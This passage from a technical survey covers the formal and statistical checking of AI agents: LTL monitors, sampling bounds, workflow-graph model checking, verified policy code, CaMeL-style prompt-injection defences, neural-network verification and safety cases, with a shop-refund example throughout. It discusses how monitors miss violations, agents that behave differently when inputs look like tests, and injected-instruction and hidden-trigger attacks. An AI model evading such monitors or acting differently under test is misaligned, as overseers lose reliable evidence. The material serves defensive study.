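Developers can also keep a set of temporal formulas as *regression tests*, which they repeat after every change to check that old behaviour still works. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) demonstrates this on a tutorial system from Google with three agents, for weather, greetings and farewells. One of its three assertions is, in LTL:

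G(to_greeting → X(say_hello ∧ X to_weather))

One assertion requires that, after the weather agent hands over to the greeting agent, the next tool call is a greeting and the one after that hands control back. It does not check the wording of the greeting, so it still works when a new model phrases it differently.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no failures. When a small version of Llama 3.2 replaced it in the greeting and farewell agents, 3 of 10 runs failed. In one of them, the greeting agent said hello and then handed control to itself. The assertions reported this single mistake twice, because the second handover created a new obligation to say hello. Anyone who counts violations to compare models should therefore group those with the same cause.

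Ten runs per version are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, even for a version with no failures. The assertions also can't detect errors that depend on meaning. In the failed run, the greeting agent told the user that it had no access to current weather data, although the system had a tool for that. An assertion about the order of calls can't check whether that statement is true.

### Formulas compared with model judges

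The clearest advantage of formulas is repeatability. A formula always gives the same verdict on a given trace, so a change in the score must come from the agent or the rules. Sharma and colleagues ran their judge once per trace, with a setting that allows its output to vary, and didn't measure how much the scores would change on a second run. If an agent's score from such a judge rises by two points after an update, a developer can't tell whether the agent improved. Formulas lose part of this advantage if a language model writes new ones for each test.

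AgentPex is much slower and more expensive to run than ContrAgent, but the difference may not matter. AgentPex needs about nine model calls, 139 seconds and $0.019 per trace. At 1,000 sessions a day, that comes to $19 and nearly 39 hours of processing, which can be split across several computers. ContrAgent takes a fraction of a millisecond per call, but someone has to write and review its rules, and an hour of an expert's time could easily cost more than running AgentPex for several days.

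ContrAgent's results on R-Judge suggest that judges are most useful for coverage. The benchmark contains 571 recorded conversations with agents, 301 of them unsafe. Xiao and colleagues wrote rules from the benchmark's own list of risks and reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. The rules found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct, which means roughly 39 missed records and 8 false alarms.

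The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about current judges. AgentAuditor, which gives a newer model access to a store of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent.

Xiao and colleagues describe the missed records as semantic, meaning the harm lay in what the agent said or meant, not in which tools it called. In the shop, a confirmation that insults Ana or promises her a second refund still satisfies R3.

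The shop needs both methods. It can check R1, R2 and R3 with formulas in every session and use a model to judge the text of the messages. It should report the two results separately, so that a new version of the judge doesn't change the measured compliance with R1.

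## What passed checks show and what a formal proof would show

Suppose the shop's monitor has reported no violation of R1, R2 or R3 for a month. The shop's manager could draw several conclusions from this, and some cover far more than others:

| Claim | What it covers | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run complied | One recorded trace | The trace is complete, its propositions have the right values, and the formula matches the policy | An event that the trace left out or mislabelled |
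| Runs like those tested seldom break the rules | Most runs from the same mix of cases, at a stated confidence | The tested runs are independent and typical of later ones | A higher violation rate in later runs |
| Every run of a model of the system complies | All paths through the model | The real system does nothing that the model leaves out | A real run that breaks the rule and is missing from the model |
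| Every run through this enforcer complies | All runs, whatever the language model proposes | Every action passes through the enforcer, which works as designed | A forbidden action that gets through or goes around it |
| The system is safe in the world | All circumstances and all kinds of harm | The rules hold and cover everything that matters | Any serious harm, even if the agent broke no rule |

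The claims get stronger from top to bottom, but a claim doesn't necessarily imply those above it. A model checker can prove that every path through an inaccurate model obeys R1 while the real agent breaks R1. An enforcer that guarantees R2 may not enforce R3.

A month of passed checks supports the top claim for each checked session individually. Supporting any of the other claims requires something more, such as an argument about sampling or a proof about the software.

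### What 300 clean runs establish

If the agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of sessions, independently each time, the chance of n sessions without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An agent that fails once in a hundred sessions would therefore rarely pass a test of 300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test falls to 5%:

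p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

After 300 clean runs, the true violation rate may well be zero, but a rate of half a percent could also produce that result. If a single violation could ruin a customer, the shop would need far more runs than it can practically do, or a different kind of evidence.

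The calculation can also mislead if the shop tests many versions of its agent or repeats tasks. If it tests 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes all 300 runs is 63%. A developer who keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent passes therefore needs a new test for the final version. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always handles a given task the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 30 runs, and the bound is 9.5%.

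Passed checks show less when the monitor misses violations. ContrAgent's rules caught about 75% of the recorded unsafe runs on SOPBench. If a monitor catches 75% of violations, 300 runs without an alarm give an upper bound of 1.3% on the violation rate, compared with 1% for a monitor that catches them all.

These bounds apply only to sessions from the same mix as the test. Suppose every test customer chats alone, but in 5% of live sessions a second person takes over the chat. If the agent opens the wrong person's order in 40% of those sessions, the overall violation rate is 2%, twice the bound, even though the test was run correctly.

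An adversary deliberately changes the mix of sessions. A phrase that makes the agent skip the identity check might occur in one ordinary session in a million, so random testing would almost never find it, but a fraudster who knows the phrase can use it in every session. The shop has to search for such phrases, and even a thorough search covers only the attacks its testers can think of.

The inference fails if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. The shop could then collect 300,000 clean runs and learn only how the agent behaves under test. Monitoring live sessions avoids part of this problem because it samples the sessions that matter, but the shop learns about a violation only when it happens.

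### Proofs about workflow graphs

A formal proof checks every possible run rather than a sample, so it needs a description of the possible runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) takes that description from the agent's own software. Many developers build agents with frameworks that represent the work as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a call to a language model, a tool or a human approval, and the arrows are the permitted transitions. Agentproof reads the graph from four such frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and checks it without running the agent.

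Suppose the shop wants a manager's approval before every refund. Agentproof can delete all approval nodes and test whether the refund node is still reachable from the start. If it is, the path Agentproof found allows a refund without approval. If it isn't, every path to a refund goes through an approval, however many loops the graph contains.

Agentproof turns each temporal rule into an automaton and model-checks the graph against it. The search treats every branch as possible, including branches the agent would never take, so it can raise false alarms.

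Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes that they wrote themselves. It found that five had structural defects, such as an email draft that never reaches the sending step, and that ten had no human approval step. They planted representative defects, so these shares don't estimate how common such defects are in practice. The search also found a missing review step that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed. Catching defects that random runs can miss is the main attraction of a proof. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

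They defined 15 temporal policies, all of which fit their small rule language. That is weak evidence that the language is sufficient, because the same team designed the language and chose the policies. It has no direct way to write R1, since it lacks past-time operators and allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether. Their policy for approving software deployments shows the cost:

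`tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`

This requires an approval after the deployment, when it is too late to prevent anything.

R3 has a related problem. Under the published definition, a rule of this form fails only if the first event happens again before the second has followed, so a workflow that issues one refund and ends without a confirmation never reaches the violation state. The software may be stricter than the published definition, since it did flag the missing review. The shop would be safer with the version of the rule with a deadline in steps.

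The proof also assumes that the extracted graph is correct. In 27 test cases with simplified stand-ins for the frameworks, the extracted nodes and arrows were all correct. But for LangGraph, the tool recognises a human step by looking for "human" in its name, so a step called "humanize_reply" could be mistaken for a human approval. Even with a perfect graph, a path through the identity node shows only that the agent called the identity service, which may have returned "no match".

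### Treating the language model as unpredictable

Workflow graphs suit agents that follow a fixed procedure. The shop's agent chooses its own next call, so its graph has an arrow from the language model to every tool and back. Some paths through that graph begin with an order lookup, so a model checker will correctly report that R1 can fail.

To get a proof, the shop has to move the rules out of the prompt and into the software around the model. For example, the software could keep each session in one of three states until it closes:

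| State | Calls that the software allows | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| New | Identity check, message, close | A match leads to "identified" |
| Identified | Lookup, refund of up to $100, message, close | A refund leads to "pending" |
| Pending | Lookup, confirmation | A successful confirmation leads back to "identified" |

The model checker now lets the language model pick any allowed call at every step, including the worst one. R1 holds on every path because no lookup is available before a match, and R2 holds because the software refuses larger refunds. No session can close with a confirmation missing. However, the language model could keep looking up orders in the "pending" state forever, so the proof doesn't show that every customer gets a confirmation. The shop could fix this by sending a standard confirmation after ten lookups.

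A proof of this kind covers anything the language model might do, so it still holds if the language model is replaced, whereas the statistical bound would need entirely new data. The proof assumes that the software follows the table and that the agent has no other way to reach the payment service. If both assumptions are true, what was proved about the formal model is guaranteed for every run through the enforcer.

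Dantas and colleagues describe AgentVerify, a system based on this idea. It treats the language model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine, with separate LTL rules for memory, tool calls, skills and human approval. Its developers tested it on 15 invented scenarios, with three random seeds for each. When they checked the complete traces after the runs, accuracy was 86.67%, compared with 80% for simple conditions on single actions. The difference, equal to one scenario in fifteen, wasn't statistically significant.

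The experiment measured how well formulas recognise violations in recorded runs, so it belongs in the top row of the table of claims. The proof depends on the state machine describing everything a real agent can do, which the experiment didn't test. Dantas and colleagues classify the study as having a high risk of bias.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A proof can also cover an agent's plan if the agent writes the whole plan in advance. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, works with such plans. One language model turns the user's request into a short program, while a second model without access to tools reads any untrusted text. CaMeL checks each tool call as the program runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the first call. It gives a model of the program to the model checker nuXmv. If some path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns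 that path to the language model that wrote the program so that it can repair it.

Some rules depend on facts that don't exist until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for the AgentDojo benchmark. On 97 ordinary tasks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user wanted. The decisions on the other 75 were:

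| | CaMeL allows the plan | CaMeL blocks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT accepts it | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT rejects it | 7 | 17 |

Nine of the 51 plans that CaMeLoT accepted were later blocked, so plans that pass the early check still need the runtime check. The early check saves work on plans that would have failed anyway.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tried rules that CaMeL can't express, using an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each of which broke one of seven rules. CaMeLoT rejected all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Because they wrote each variant to break a rule, the result shows what the rules can express, not how many unsafe plans the system would catch in practice. One rule requires every plan to isolate the affected computer, although the agent's job includes closing false alarms, and the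 model checker would enforce it as strictly as a sensible rule.

A passed check covers every path through the model of the plan, but the model leaves out the conditions on branches. Suppose the planning model mistakenly writes a plan that looks up Ana's order only if her identity check *failed*. This plan and the correct one have the same model, because both have an identity check followed by a branch with a lookup on one side. The checker proves that an identity check comes before every lookup and accepts both plans. CaMeLoT also treats the tools as black boxes, so the proof doesn't cover what they do with a call.

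### Proving the policy code correct

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply proof to the enforcer. A language model turns a written security request into a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes the conditions that the function has to meet. After a round of questions about ambiguities and a round of ordinary tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

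{precondition} program {postcondition}

It means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the program finishes and the postcondition is then true. For the shop, the function might be:

```
def allow_refund(amount, identified):
    return identified and amount <= 100
```

A suitable postcondition is that the function returns "true" exactly when the customer is identified and the amount is at most 100. With "only when" instead of "exactly when", a function that refuses every refund would pass. The proof covers every possible amount, which no set of tests can do. One such amount is −5,000, which the rule allows because it is below the limit. If a negative refund charges the customer, the rule is wrong, even though the shop has proved that its code implements it correctly.

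The proof covers only what the function does after it receives its arguments. In VeriGuard, a language model extracts these arguments from the agent's input, output and context. If the model extracts 40 when the amount in the tool call is 140, the verified function approves the refund. The shop could avoid this error by using ordinary code to copy the amount from the tool call. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can write the wrong conditions, so the guarantee depends on a person checking them.

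VeriGuard was tested on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through injected instructions, altered memories and hidden triggers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate fell from 51.9% to 0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 42.1% to 63.3%.

The 0% attack success rate is weak evidence for the value of the proof. A language model that judged each action directly also reached 0%, though the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. Miculicich and colleagues report that when they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof adds coverage of inputs outside the benchmark, which the benchmark can't measure.

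Two other results show how a system can fail even when it uses a verified function. When the system only told the agent about a violation and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0% when it also stopped the offending tool call. On a test of access rules for websites, VeriGuard caught 99% of forbidden actions with two of the three language models, so some forbidden actions got past a policy that had been through the full procedure.

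### Proofs about a neural network itself

The proofs so far allow the language model to do anything. Researchers can also prove facts about a neural network directly, in the form of *input-output properties*. Such a property states that for every input in some region, the output meets some condition. A common example is robustness. Let x₀ be an image that a network f correctly labels as a stop sign. The property requires that no small change to the image alters the label:

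for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε at every pixel, f(x) = "stop sign"

The region contains far too many images to test one by one, so a verifier computes bounds on what the network can output for the whole region. Suppose a number x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two parts of a network each pass it on unchanged, as a and b. The network outputs a − b, and the property requires an output below 0.15. A simple method ignores the fact that a and b are always equal, so its upper bound on the output is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the proof fails. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0.5, the upper bound in each half is 0.1, which proves the property. The real output is always 0, so the first proof failed because the bound was loose. Large networks have millions of such dependencies, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

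An annual competition compares the best tools for verifying neural networks. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines repeated splitting with bounds that track some dependencies.

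VGG-16, an image classifier in the 2026 set, has 138 million parameters. Its properties cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values in the image. These are the problems the organisers set, and a tool may time out on many of them. Qwen3-8B, the small language model in Agent-C's tests, has about 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

Parameter count understates the gap because modern language models are *transformers*, a design that is harder to bound than older image networks. The two transformers in a benchmark for this design have only two and three layers, and the team that proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so a verifier might prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a region when that answer is wrong.

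Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each operation. A network can behave differently from its mathematical description when an output lies very close to a limit. In 2026, the competition's organisers specified which software decides such cases. This makes the decision repeatable, but it doesn't establish what would happen on another computer. Verifiers are also programs and can have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

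For a language model, the harder problem is stating the property. Nobody can use limits on numbers to describe "every message that asks for someone else's order" or "a reply that helps a fraudster". The shop could still use input-output proofs for a smaller component. If it uses a small network to score refund requests for fraud, it could prove that more unpaid bills never lower the score. Several benchmarks in the competition contain properties of this type.

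### A proposal for guaranteed safety

The strongest claim in the table, that a system is safe in the world, is the aim of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024. They propose that developers build AI systems with three further components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it.
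- A **safety specification** states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic. For the shop, the verifier might prove that the agent causes a loss of more than $100 in at most one session in a million, provided that the world model describes customers, staff and outside services correctly. The runtime monitors in earlier sections have a specification but usually no world model, so their verdicts cover tool calls but not their effects. A world model would let the shop reason about those effects.

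Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Proving that a given DNA sequence can't hurt anyone would require a model of the human body that biologists don't have. Even a good model would need detailed measurements of the system's starting state, which nobody can collect for a whole society.

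"Harm" is just as hard to specify. Suppose the shop's agent sends a confirmation to the address on Ana's account, as R3 requires, and her abusive husband reads the same mailbox. He learns from the message that she has returned a suitcase. Whether the message was safe to send depends on facts about Ana's life that the shop doesn't know and shouldn't collect.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that many useful guarantees need much less. Engineers who want to keep the voltage in a power grid within limits can measure it and have good equations for it. They can also describe uncertain parts cautiously. For example, the world model can allow the mail service any delay of up to 24 hours instead of predicting when it delivers a message. A monitor can check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a simpler backup if they don't.

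These replies are convincing for narrow tasks, but not for the broadest claim. A more cautious model leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe. If the model allows for the mail service failing forever, no agent can guarantee a confirmation. If the model excludes that possibility, the guarantee no longer applies when it happens. AI systems that are good at mathematics could make both models and proofs take much less work to produce, but they can't supply measurements that nobody has made. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for a general-purpose assistant and much weaker for a controller whose dangers depend on a few measured quantities.

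ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to develop this approach and try it in fields such as energy networks. The stronger part of the argument applies to such fields.

### How strong the published evidence is

The survey by Dantas and colleagues grades the evidence for nine main claims in research on safe agents. It uses GRADE, a scheme from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of these problems:

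- The studies have weak methods, for example because they test a single family of models.
- Independent studies disagree.
- The tests differ too much from real use.
- The figure is imprecise, often because it comes from a single study.

Seven of the nine claims have a final rating of Very Low, so further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the claims that Agent-C and AgentSpec reached perfect conformance in some tests and that Agentproof detects defects quickly. Dantas and colleagues note that GRADE itself starts observational studies at Low. Under that stricter rule, the two claims rated Moderate would drop to Low.

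Those two claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write grammatically valid LTL more than 90% of the time. Neither is about a method that makes agents safer. Valid formulas can still be wrong, as translation errors show.

The grades apply to measured results, not to theorems. Readers can trust the mathematics of these systems much more than their success rates. Nobody needs to repeat the proof that a graph search finds every path, but more studies could easily change the estimate of how often extracted graphs match real agents.

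One weakness of the survey is that a single reviewer selected its studies, although three authors later repeated the screening and largely agreed. It also wrongly lists the extra time Agent-C needs as unreported, when Kamath and colleagues report it. Errors like this don't change the overall picture, since most of the claims rest on one or two studies.

### Monitors in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power rarely have one proof that covers everything. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Part of the shop's case might look like this:

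| Claim | Evidence | What the monitor contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 reaches the payment service | A proof of the checking code, and an inspection showing that every payment passes through it | It blocks larger refunds |
| The amount in the trace is the amount paid | A daily comparison with the bank's records | It supplies the trace |
| Customers get a correct confirmation | Monitoring of R3, and a sample of messages that staff read | It detects missing messages but not wrong ones |
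| Live sessions resemble the tested ones | Counts of disputes, new tools and changes of model | It collects the counts and raises an alarm when they shift |
| The rules cover the serious ways to cause harm | A review of possible accidents, complaints and past incidents | Almost nothing |

The monitor enforces some rules directly and warns the shop when an assumption behind the other evidence is no longer true. The second use is easy to neglect. If disputes rise from 2% to 10% of sessions, the old test of 300 runs no longer supports the case, even if the agent hasn't yet broken a rule.

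The case should also state what each test of the monitor covers. OpenAI's replay of past incidents, described in the opening section, is evidence that its new safeguards recognise failures similar to those it already knew about, but it doesn't measure how often they would miss a new kind. If a company wants to use a second monitor as a backup, it has to show that the two don't miss the same failures, because a backup that tends to fail when the first monitor does can be almost worthless.

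If a monitor has raised no alarm for a month, the agent may have behaved well, or the monitor may have stopped receiving events after a software update. To tell the difference, the shop can send a $140 refund through a test account every morning and confirm that the monitor blocks it.
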